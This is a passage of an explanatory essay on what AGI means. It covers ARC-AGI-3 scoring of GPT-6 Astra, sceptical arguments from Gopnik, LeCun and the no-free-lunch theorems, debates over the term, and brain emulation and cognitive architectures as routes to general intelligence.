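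These results don't show how OpenAI prepared Astra. But TNW reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its broad index of model abilities, the same as the model it replaced. If Astra were much better at learning anything new, that score should probably have risen too, unless the index mostly tests skills that both models already had.

Chollet's formula would account for this preparation by counting a model's training before the test as part of its priors. Any relevant knowledge increases P and can also reduce GD, while general knowledge with no bearing on the game would barely matter. The ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions within the game. A model that had practised on a million similar games would therefore get the same score as a beginner that used the same number of actions, while the formula would rank the beginner far higher. Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems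 with more built-in knowledge than a test assumes should not take it, which would exclude every large language model whose training has taught it about puzzles of this kind. The adult testers also had years of schooling and, in many cases, experience with video games, so the score compares experienced players rather than learners who start with equal knowledge.

The scoring rule also does not count a model's internal reasoning. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed, so by cost Astra was still far less efficient than people. Chollet had mentioned computing, time and energy as other kinds of efficiency that a measure could include.

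### Why a perfect score does not prove AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Fifty-five games cannot establish that a system has this ability. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, and real work often differs in all three respects. ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but, unlike some executives, does not call it AGI. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

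Chollet predicted in 2019 that a system able to solve ARC, later called ARC-AGI-1, at a human level could learn a wide range of other human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called the prediction highly speculative and compared it to the hope in the 1970s that progress on chess would lead to progress on a broad range of mental abilities. Models were close to solving ARC-AGI-1 by the time the foundation published *ARC-AGI-3*, but the paper still described their reasoning as reliable only in fields where they had plenty of knowledge and an exact way to check their answers.

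ARC Prize designs each version around things that people find easy and current AI finds hard. A low score is therefore good evidence that a system is not an AGI, but a high score does not show that it is one, so it is hard to say when the series should end. It could naturally end when nobody can invent a new task that ordinary people learn quickly and the best machine does not. ARC Prize is instead considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. Few of the people who learned its games in eight minutes could pass a test of AI research, so such a test would need a different human standard.

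## The case that there is no general intelligence to build

Every definition so far assumes that general intelligence exists and that the difficulty is measuring it. Some prominent researchers reject that assumption. The Berkeley psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." Sceptics of AGI make several claims that are easy to confuse, though none implies another. Some deny that any mind is general, some deny that thinking can be separated from bodies and societies, and some object that "AGI" is a disputed word that serves the interests of those who use it.

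### Specialised minds

Gopnik argues that different problems call for different abilities, and that these abilities can interfere with each other. Young children make new connections quickly, so they are flexible learners, but minds that change so fast are bad at long-term planning. She expects similar limits in machines.

The positive correlations behind the g factor don't refute her. Richer households tend to have both bigger houses and better cars, even though each household has to spend less on one to spend more on the other. Similarly, abilities could compete within each mind while some people have more of all of them. But such a trade-off limits how well one mind can do everything at once, and still allows it to do a great many things fairly well. Developers, unlike parents, can also copy a model, let one copy keep learning and leave the other unchanged to make the plans.

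Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving his job as an AI researcher at Meta, went further than Gopnik in a December 2025 podcast interview. He called people's belief that their intelligence is general "simply an illusion", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. His main example was chess, which he thinks people play terribly because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves.

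*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, develops the argument. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history, is good only by human standards, since it is not particularly difficult to write a program that beats him. Evolution made people good at what their ancestors needed to survive, such as moving around. These skills seem easy to us but are hard for computers, while the reverse is true of chess, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Goldfeder and colleagues think we overlook how narrow our abilities are because we cannot perceive the ones we lack.

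They consider two reasons for calling humans general: a typical educated adult can do many different things, and humanity as a whole can produce specialists in anything from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They call both circular, because each uses human tasks to define generality and then finds that humans are general.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks people can learn to do everything well, but "general" doesn't usually mean that. A general hospital is still general even though it can't treat every disease and a heart clinic may be better at heart surgery. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the name of a field's goal matters, because researchers who take people as the model of generality may settle for imitating them. That is a good reason to choose a better name, but it doesn't show that a machine with very broad abilities is impossible.

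### The no-free-lunch theorems

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a mathematical argument based on the no-free-lunch theorems. In the version about learning from examples, if every possible rule is equally likely to be true, all learning methods are equally accurate on unseen cases. In the smallest example, two inputs, A and B, are each labeled "yes" or "no", so four rules are possible. A learner sees A's label and has to guess B's. The table shows when each method of guessing is right.

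| True rule | Copy A's label | Say the opposite of A's label | Always say yes | Always say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes, B yes | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| A yes, B no | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| A no, B yes | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| A no, B no | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

These are the only methods that don't involve chance, and each is right under exactly two of the four rules. More evidence wouldn't help, because if there were 21 inputs and the first 20 were all labeled "yes", two rules would still fit, one for each possible label of the last input. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that when we average over all possibilities, no method beats random guessing on unseen cases, so learning is impossible.

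Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no machine could be good at everything a computer can compute. They also argue that a system that divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

The theorem depends on treating every rule as equally likely, but in the real world some rules are more likely than others. Suppose A and B are two mushrooms of the same species, each labeled as poisonous or not. The labels will nearly always match, so we might give the two matching rules a probability of 45% each and the other two 5% each. Copying A's label is now right 90% of the time, saying the opposite is right 10% of the time, and each fixed answer is right half the time. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a general formula in which a method's accuracy on new cases depends on how well the method is "aligned" with the real world.

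*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) calls the assumption of equal probabilities "unmotivated". A weaker theorem, which doesn't need that assumption, shows that every learning method has an expected error rate above 25% in some situation where another method makes no errors. So no method is the best at everything. But *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that such failures don't matter if the method is never used on the problems that cause them. It argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it.

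A related theorem covers optimisation, the search for the best of many options. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state exactly when all search methods do equally well on average over a set of problems. The problems must be equally likely, and swapping the scores among the options in any of them must always give a problem in the set. Finding the highest point in a range of hills doesn't meet this condition, because nearby points have similar heights, and swapping the heights at random would destroy the slopes that make walking uphill a sensible strategy. Sets that meet the condition are very rare. With four options that each score 0 or 1, only 31 of the 65,535 possible sets of problems qualify.

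Logic alone cannot prove that the world will keep its structure, as the philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century, but this is just as much of a problem for specialists. Unless we assume something about the world, the no-free-lunch theorems also give us no reason to prefer one scientist's hypothesis to another's, so if they ruled out general intelligence, they would rule out science too. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) similarly objects that the theorems would make all general learning futile, which contradicts our experience.

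The energy argument fails because many tasks can share one skill. A child who learns to add can add infinitely many pairs of numbers without dividing her energy among them.

The theorems rule out a machine that beats guessing on an equally weighted average of all conceivable problems, and no definition of AGI requires one. Goldfeder and colleagues reject even Legg and Hutter's measure as infeasible because it covers every computable environment. But that measure gives most of the weight to simple environments and has no pass mark, so it doesn't require a machine to do well everywhere.

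### General or universal

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded to LeCun on X the same month. He called LeCun "just plain incorrect" and said he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it is learning. By "general", he meant that a system could in theory learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. He was drawing on the idea of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step procedure, and he thinks that human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines.

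Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this. They add that even if it is true, real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. The share is certainly tiny. For example, a rule that answers yes or no based on 20 yes-or-no facts has to cover 1,048,576 combinations of facts, and the number of possible rules has more than 315,000 digits. But almost all of these rules have no pattern, so specialists and generalists alike could learn one only by memorising its answers. The number of possible rules is therefore no reason to prefer specialists to generalists.

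Hassabis's definition, by contrast, is too easy to meet. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, point out that if general intelligence meant being able to compute anything computable with the resources available, a laptop would be an AGI. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but someone else has to do the part that takes intelligence, which is writing the program.

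Hassabis made the stronger argument that people invented chess, modern science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Their abilities therefore extend far beyond the tasks that shaped them. Even LeCun's chess example partly supports Hassabis, because people overcame their weakness at searching through moves by writing programs that do it well.

LeCun and Hassabis therefore agree about most of the facts. Both believe that people are better at some things than others and can learn many things their ancestors never did. They disagree mostly about whether "general" is the right word for this.

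### The goal LeCun prefers

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI). An SAI could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they cannot. They would measure an SAI by how quickly it learns. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they refuse to call SAI general. They also reject his use of human intelligence as the standard, partly because programs can pass the human level by playing against themselves, without imitating anyone.

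They expect to reach SAI with specialists rather than one machine that does everything, and they think an AI that predicts protein structures should not also fold the laundry. They support this with examples from biology and machine learning. Organisms with traits suited to many environments never have the ideal traits for any one of them. Learning one task can make a neural network worse at another, which is called "negative transfer". AlphaFold predicts protein structures so well because its developers designed and trained it for that purpose.

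This argument is plausible for two systems with the same resources. But the developer of a general model can spread its cost over many uses, and so can afford to make it much larger. On the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles, for example, large general models soon far outscored the small model that won the 2025 competition. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that a single system with specialised parts might match the specialists. Some large models already work this way, using only some of their weights for each query. Such a system could still pass Nilsson's employment test, so the argument for specialisation is more about how to build an AGI than about whether anyone can.

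SAI would be harder to achieve than AGI on most definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter requires an AGI to beat people at most paid work, whereas an SAI must be able to learn to beat them at everything they do. SAI is also no easier to test for. Goldfeder and colleagues do not define which tasks beyond human ability are useful, and they say the exact definition matters little to their argument, but it would matter to anyone deciding whether a system was an SAI. Measuring the speed of learning also requires choosing the tasks and deciding how well a system must do them to count as having learned them.

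So LeCun objects to the name "AGI" but not to the project of building very capable machines. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI "a misnomer" and said Meta called its own goal "Advanced Machine Intelligence". He wanted systems with lasting memory, the ability to plan, and a mental model of the physical world learned from sources such as video. He also told the podcast that people who expected AGI within a year or two were "completely delusional". He was objecting to their timeline and their reliance on language models.

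### Bodies and other people

Other sceptics think the mistake is to treat intelligence as something that happens only in the head. According to the theory of embodied cognition, human thinking depends on the body's senses and movements and on its surroundings. Dietrich and colleagues also stress motivation, which many researchers now consider an integral part of intelligence. They point out that the motivation in AI systems comes from the people who train and use them.

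Dietrich and colleagues describe human thinking as a joint effort. People write shopping lists, look things up on their phones and ask colleagues for help, so someone solving a problem is almost always using some other intelligence or a record of it. They also doubt that people have general intelligence, because generations have failed to solve many ethical, social and political problems.

Melanie Mitchell also thinks it is a fallacy that intelligence is all in the brain. If she is right, the "cognitive tasks" in many definitions can't be clearly separated from other tasks. A nurse deciding whether to call a doctor might notice a patient's colour, smell and breathing, and how the patient sits up. If she types these observations into a computer and asks for advice, she has already done much of the thinking by deciding what to mention. A system that then gives good advice has done only part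 of the task, even though the task seems to be purely one of judgement.

This is a strong objection to the idea that mental and physical work are easy to separate. Researchers can avoid the problem by classifying work by how it is received and delivered. The Remote Labor Index, for instance, uses projects that a freelancer receives and delivers as computer files. This boundary is fairly clear, but a system that did all such work would be general only within it. Researchers could also include physical work in the definition, as Nilsson did.

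It is harder to show that a machine without a body could never think well. People acquire their abilities through their bodies, but a machine might acquire similar ones in another way. No single sense seems to be essential even for people. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight as a baby, became a professor of mathematics at Cambridge. He still had a body and a community, so his case doesn't show that a mind could do without both.

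LeCun takes a middle position. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he says that intelligence needs "some grounding in some reality", and that language alone doesn't provide it. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes of data, assuming 20 million bytes a second through the optic nerve for 16 hours a day. But much of what a child sees hardly changes from one second to the next, and *Highlights* disputes this estimate, saying the real amount of information is probably orders of magnitude lower. Even if LeCun's estimate is right, it is a reason to train machines on video or put them in robots, which developers can do.

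The social argument matters more for comparing people with machines than for deciding whether AGI is possible. One person with no tools, books or colleagues can do very little of what humanity can do. A test that lets a machine search the web but gives the person only a pencil compares a person working alone with a machine that has society's help. Dietrich and colleagues go further and conclude that any feasible AGI will include people as part of the system. But they don't rule out a machine that uses tools and gets help from other machines, and such a machine would have much of the same support.

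They also object on moral grounds to building a machine with a human-like psychology, which could probably suffer and fear death. They think it would be wrong to build one out of curiosity or for the satisfaction of having created our equal, and that building one to work for us would amount to building a slave. They would rather have AI systems that make up for human weaknesses and are good at teamwork.

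The argument depends on the machine having feelings or something close to them. Dietrich and colleagues think a system with enough psychology for human-like intelligence would register stress, including stress about imagined future events, and they count that as suffering. But they say nobody knows how human-like a generally intelligent system has to be. If it doesn't need fear and distress, their objection applies only to AGI designs that copy people too closely.

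### A disputed word

The remaining sceptics worry more about how the term "AGI" affects research and politics than about what machines could do. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described certain concepts from politics, art and morality as "essentially contested". Competent people never stop arguing about how to apply them, because the words both describe something and praise it. Calling a country a democracy usually implies approval, so people who value elections and people who value equality each want the word to reflect what they care about.

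*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies Gallie's idea to AGI. "Intelligence" is also a term of praise, it covers several abilities that people can weigh differently, and new cases can change how people use the word. The paper therefore predicts that the argument over AGI won't end just because researchers learn more about what AI systems can do. It does not claim that AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, which include an example that all sides accept. The human mind is an obvious candidate, but LeCun denies that it is general, and Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't rely on it.

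The prediction is convincing if it allows that evidence can settle some cases. People who disagree about what democracy is can still agree that an absolute monarchy isn't a democracy. Similarly, nobody thinks a pocket calculator is an AGI, and there would be little dispute about a machine that met every proposed definition. Contested concepts are hardest to apply to cases between these extremes.

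Those cases also give power to whoever chooses the definition, because an announcement that AGI has arrived can raise a company's value or trigger regulation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recommends asking who wrote a definition, who benefits from it, who decides whether a system meets it, whether outsiders can check or appeal the decision, and who may change the definition. It also notes that a company's interest in a definition doesn't make the definition wrong.

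The linguist Emily Bender objects to the word "intelligence", arguing that it encourages people to imagine a mind behind fluent text and that attempts to rank people by intelligence have a long history of racism. Mitchell argues more mildly in Scientific American that the terms people use influence how they think about AI systems. She notes that some scientists at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop wanted to call their field "complex information processing". The magazine itself suggests that if AGI had a name like that, we might be slower to see machines as human or to fear an AI apocalypse. Gopnik calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan". They may all be right about the effects of the word, but a machine that could do most people's jobs would put the same people out of work whatever it was called.

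In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case against AGI as a goal. They worry that the familiar term hides disagreement about what it means. People discuss how to reach AGI as if they had already agreed on the goal, and treat choices about whose needs matter as purely technical. The authors don't object to contested concepts as such, and they cite an argument that disagreement about "privacy" is useful because it lets the concept adapt to new technology.

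They also think the vagueness of AGI makes bad science worse. A researcher who hasn't said exactly what an experiment is testing can interpret almost any result as progress. In one example, researchers described a model's ability to link specific objects with a more general visual context as evidence of "imagination", without showing that it had much to do with human imagination.

"Generality" causes similar trouble. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of the word in AI research, including the variety of a system's tasks, the variety of its data, and its success on data it was not trained on. They use "generality debt" to mean relying on a tool's flexibility to put off difficult decisions. For example, the developer of a drug-dose calculator has to decide which patients it is for and how often it may be wrong, but a company selling a general assistant can leave those questions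 open, even though some customers will ask it about drug doses.

Other parts of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' case apply to AI research in general. They blame incentives for the pursuit of record scores on benchmarks that are a poor guide to real use, and they suspect that ARC has become another such benchmark. They also argue that excluding affected communities from research leads to worse products. Their example is image recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas, but that was a narrow system, so developers can make this mistake without aiming at AGI. They claim only that talk of AGI makes these problems worse, and they support this with examples, without comparing research that aims at AGI with research that doesn't.

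They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals, divide computing power more evenly among them, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing those goals. They admit they cannot rule out that better definitions of AGI would be enough, but they argue that many people want AGI precisely because it gives the whole field one large goal, which conflicts with having many specific ones. If the field does need a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This is a better goal, but people disagree about what benefits them at least as much as they disagree about intelligence.

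These arguments don't show that AGI is impossible. If Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right, there is reason to spend less on trying to build it, so their case has more practical consequences than an objection to the name. Their strongest argument is that AGI competes with specific goals for money and computing power, and their weakest relies on the vagueness of the term.

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving answered the complaint about vagueness by arguing that a vague destination can still give a clear direction to someone far from it. A traveller in Lisbon can set off for Eastern Europe without knowing exactly where it begins. AI researchers were in a similar position for a long time. The developers of Deep Blue could have known that a system able to learn many different tasks would be a step towards AGI, whichever definition they used.

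Irving's reply becomes weaker as the traveller gets closer. A traveller who has reached Vienna needs to know where Eastern Europe begins to decide whether to keep going. GPT-6 Astra had an almost perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could keep its reasoning between moves, but it failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Developers who define AGI as quick learning might think they were nearly there, while those who define it as doing people's jobs would still have a long way to go. The two groups would probably work on different problems next.

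## Designs copied from the human brain or mind

The human brain is the only widely accepted proof that general intelligence is possible, so it is the one working model that people trying to build AGI can study. Copying it also avoids much of the argument about definitions, because a machine that did everything a person's brain does would have that person's abilities, however anyone listed or weighted them. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford University, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) saw it as an advantage that copying a brain had a well-defined goal, whereas AI researchers had no clear way to measure how far they were from success.

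Designs based on the human brain or mind differ in how much they copy. Whole brain emulation copies the structure of a particular brain, cell by cell, which takes enormous amounts of measurement and computing power. Brain-inspired algorithms copy principles, such as the way the brain learns, and apply them in a new system. Cognitive architectures ignore the cells and copy the functions that psychologists attribute to the mind, such as memory and attention, so they require a good theory of how the mind works.

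### Emulating a brain

A simulation of a brain only has to match its outward behaviour, but an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate this with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary didn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

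To make an emulation, researchers first have to scan the brain. With current methods this means preserving a dead brain chemically, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photographing each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the images have to show details as small as about 5 nanometres.

Software then lines up the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. People correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome.

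Next, researchers describe each neuron with a set of equations. In a common simple model, incoming signals raise or lower a neuron's voltage, which gradually leaks back to its resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, signals the neurons it connects to, and resets. Suppose the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest and each signal adds one millivolt. Twenty signals within a few milliseconds will make the neuron fire, but twenty spread over a second won't, because the added voltage leaks away between signals. More detailed models divide each neuron into small compartments and calculate the flow of charged particles through each one. Researchers choose the settings by comparing the model with recordings from living brains.

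Finally, a computer updates all the equations thousands of times per second. It also simulates a body and surroundings, since a brain needs something to sense and control. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the simulated body and surroundings to take only a tiny fraction of the computing power.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, of which 69 billion are in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Estimates of the number of synapses range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. In Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, the computing power needed to run a copy of the brain depends mostly on how much biological detail the copy has to include.

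| What the model tracks | Items to update | Calculations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| Firing of individual neurons | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical state of each neuron's compartments | 10¹⁶ | 10²² |
| The above, plus small molecules such as neurotransmitters | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁵ |
| The above, plus proteins and gene activity | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁶ |
| Every molecule | 10²⁵ | 10⁴³ |

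The estimates come from multiplying the number of items by the calculations per update and the updates per second. For small molecules, this is 10¹⁸ × 1,000 × 10,000, or 10²⁵. The figures for individual neurons multiply to 10¹⁹ rather than the 10¹⁸ listed, but a tenfold error hardly matters in a table that covers 28 orders of magnitude.

Most experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford thought that a brain emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and small molecules. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which performs about 4 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second, would have to be 2.5 times as fast to simulate the firing of neurons and 25 million times as fast to simulate small molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues add that memory and the speed at which processors exchange data now limit large simulations more than processing power does.

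A system can be emulated only if there is some level below which its details stop mattering. Computers have such a level, so software can reproduce an old games console by copying what happens to its bits, without simulating the electric currents in its chips. Turbulent water has no such level, because tiny eddies affect large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has one, and they accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if it did not.

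### How far emulation has got

Researchers have complete wiring diagrams only for very small animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a worm 1 mm long | 300 | Complete, for several individuals |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, with corrections under way |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex |
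| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked |

The most impressive results have come from work on the fruit fly. People spent 33 person-years correcting software's tracing of a female fly's brain, which has more than 50 million synapses. In 2024 Philip Shiu, a co-author of the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, and his colleagues used the resulting wiring diagram to model over 127,000 of the fly's neurons. They based the strength of each connection on the diagram and used predictions of each neuron's chemical signals to decide whether it excited or inhibited others.

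Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, a factor that scaled the effect of every synapse. They set it so that activating the neurons that taste sugar made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then used the model to make 164 predictions that they could check in experiments, such as what would happen if they silenced a particular neuron, and 91% were correct. But they concentrated on the circuits for feeding and grooming, which biologists already knew well. Their model also has no activity until something stimulates it, unlike a real fly's brain.

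The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon Systems has connected a model based on Shiu's to a simulated body and produced several behaviours. Eon had not released the part that links brain and body, so outsiders could not check how much of the behaviour came from the brain model. The company also plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, which seems unlikely because nobody has a wiring diagram of one.

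The largest mapped piece of mouse brain, a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers recorded the neurons' activity while the mouse was alive, then sliced and scanned the same tissue, so they can compare the cells' activity with their connections. Such matched data are very rare. By January 2025, people had checked the outgoing fibres of only about 1,700 of the neurons.

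Much larger simulations exist, but they are not copies of a brain. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex that ran on Fugaku, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Its makers used databases of cell types and connections between brain regions, so individual synapses do not correspond to those of any real mouse. The simulation is good evidence that computers can handle models of this size, but much weaker evidence that anyone knows what they should contain.

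Mapping a brain is getting cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that a full wiring diagram of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200 to $300 million for imaging, plus $7 to $21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now estimates about five years and $100 million. The savings would come from a gel that swells brain tissue to twenty times its size, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and software that corrects most tracing errors. Nobody has yet combined these methods on a whole mouse brain. A human brain has 2,000 to 2,800 times the volume, so mapping one at the same price per cubic millimetre would cost $200 to $280 billion. The essay forecasts the first emulation of a human brain within the next few decades.

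Recording a brain in action is harder than mapping it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. Light scatters in brain tissue, so the methods that can follow many cells cannot reach deep regions of a mouse brain. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, a review led by Ruohan Zhang at the University of Warwick concludes that measurement is a bigger barrier than computing power. The review concerns the "digital twin", which has to keep up with a living person's changing brain. An AGI would not have to do this, so one very good scan might be enough.

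Other projects aim to train a model on data instead of assembling it from a scan. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model on brain data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes doubts about its usefulness and feasibility. Such a model could predict recordings well without working as the brain does, in which case it would have the same weakness as the model trained on a diary.

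### What the worm's wiring leaves out

A wiring diagram has not been enough to emulate even the worm *C. elegans*, which has 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of tracing neurons by hand, but forty years later no model reproduces everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl but not learn. A more recent model, BAAIWorm, includes 136 of the neurons and zigzags towards food, but its makers had to tune the connections until the activity resembled recordings from real worms.

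The worm's wiring diagram shows where neurons meet but not how strongly one affects another. In 2023 researchers activated the neurons in the worm's head with light, one at a time, and watched how the others responded. They tested 23,433 pairs, and signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict. One reason is that neurons also release neuropeptides, chemicals that can affect cells the releasing neuron has no synapses with. The worm has more than 300 of these, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included them.

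Worms also differ from each other more than biologists once thought. As many as 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can vary between individuals of the same age and sex, yet the animals behave in broadly similar ways. Either many of those connections matter little or different combinations can produce the same behavior. This makes emulation easier in one way, since a copy may not need every synapse to be right. But it also makes a copy harder to check, because a model with the wrong settings can match the recorded activity and then fail in a new situation.

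The fly model shows that researchers can predict a lot from wiring when they also know which neurons excite and which inhibit. The fly may also be a better guide to people than the worm is, since many of the worm's neurons don't fire in the all-or-nothing way that most human neurons do. Sandberg and Bostrom never expected wiring alone to be enough, so they considered models with ion channels and neurotransmitters. The worm therefore suggests that the simplest and least demanding kind of emulation will not work, but it is not evidence against emulation in general.

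An emulation that had lost its donor's memories would fall short as a copy of that person, but if it could still learn a trade, it would satisfy most definitions of AGI. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation of a particular individual, with most of that person's memories and skills, from one that merely behaves and learns as humans in general do. They also describe an emulation that can perform all the tasks of a normal human job, which is close to Nilsson's employment test.

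### Copying how the brain learns

The human genome is far too small to specify every connection in the brain. It has about three billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes of information. Storing even one bit for each of the roughly 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex, the largest part of the cerebral cortex, would take about 20 terabytes, some 27,000 times as much. Genes must therefore supply rules for growing and adjusting a brain, and experience must supply much of the rest. Anyone who discovered those rules could build a machine that learned as people do without scanning anyone's brain.

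NeuroAI is a research programme that looks for such principles in neuroscience and applies them to AI. Neuroscience has inspired successful AI designs before. Convolutional neural networks, which made computers good at recognising images, use the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture. The idea was inspired by cells in the visual cortex that each respond to a small part of what an animal sees. In 2023 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and a large group of colleagues, including Bengio and LeCun, argued that AI should next learn from the skills that people share with other animals, such as moving through an unpredictable world. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave like a real one. Zanichelli and colleagues say that such a test remains difficult to put into practice.

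In another fly example, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of about 45,000 artificial neurons with the wiring of the fly's visual system. They trained it to detect movement in film clips, and this training supplied the settings they could not measure. The artificial neurons came to respond to movement much as the corresponding cells in real flies do. When the researchers disrupted the wiring, the match got much worse.

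Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has described what an AGI based on the brain's principles might look like. He divides the brain into two systems. The larger one, which includes the cortex and the cerebellum, starts life with almost no useful knowledge and learns from experience. The smaller one, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, comes largely from the genes. It produces drives such as hunger, pain and the desire for company, and so determines what the larger system learns to want.

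On this account, engineers could copy the learning system and write their own version of the drives. The resulting brain-like machine would learn and plan in a human way but might have no interest in friendship or fairness. This approach depends on whether the cortex starts out as a general learner. Some neuroscientists think evolution gave its regions more specialised structure from the start. If so, the learning system would be harder to copy separately.

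### Copying the functions of the mind

Cognitive architectures model the mind without modelling neurons. Soar, which Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began developing in the early 1980s, is a program with separate memories for facts, past events and skills, and a working memory for the current situation. It stores skills as rules of the form "if this is the case, do that" and acts by repeating a short decision cycle.

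Suppose a robot running Soar has to make tea. The cycle begins when its camera adds to working memory the facts that the kettle is empty and the cup is in the cupboard. All the rules that match these facts then take effect at the same time. One rule might add the fact that the kettle cannot boil yet, while others propose filling it or fetching the cup, and another ranks filling it first because boiling takes time. Soar compares the proposals and chooses one. Further rules carry out the choice by sending commands to the robot's arm, and the cycle starts again with the new situation.

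When Soar's rules do not settle which option is better, it treats the choice as a separate problem, and might simulate the result of each option or retrieve a record of what happened last time. When it finds an answer, it stores the reasoning as a new rule so that it can make the same choice immediately in future, a simple version of how practice turns deliberate thought into habit.

One cycle stands for about 50 milliseconds of human thought, so a person making tea for ten minutes would go through about 12,000 cycles. ACT-R, a rival architecture by the psychologist John Anderson, also works in steps of about 50 milliseconds but applies only one rule at a time. Psychologists use it mainly to predict how long a task will take people and what mistakes they will make.

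In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, who had worked on ACT-R, noticed that their architectures had grown alike and proposed a "standard model of the mind". It has five parts: perception, movement, working memory, a long-term memory for facts, and another for skills. The parts run at the same time and communicate through working memory. Skills select one deliberate act per cycle, and all complex thought consists of long sequences of such acts. Both long-term memories keep learning. The three researchers offered the model as a summary of what researchers in the field agreed on, which others could add to, and not as a finished design for AGI.

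The standard model is a useful list of what a mind may need, including the ability to store new memories, on which GPT-5 scored zero. But it gives little account of where the knowledge comes from. Somebody has to write the first rules, which proved laborious with the expert systems of the 1980s. Soar can turn its reasoning into new rules, but it needs knowledge to reason from. Several research groups have therefore tried putting a language model inside a cognitive architecture to supply that knowledge.

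### Whether a faithful copy would come first

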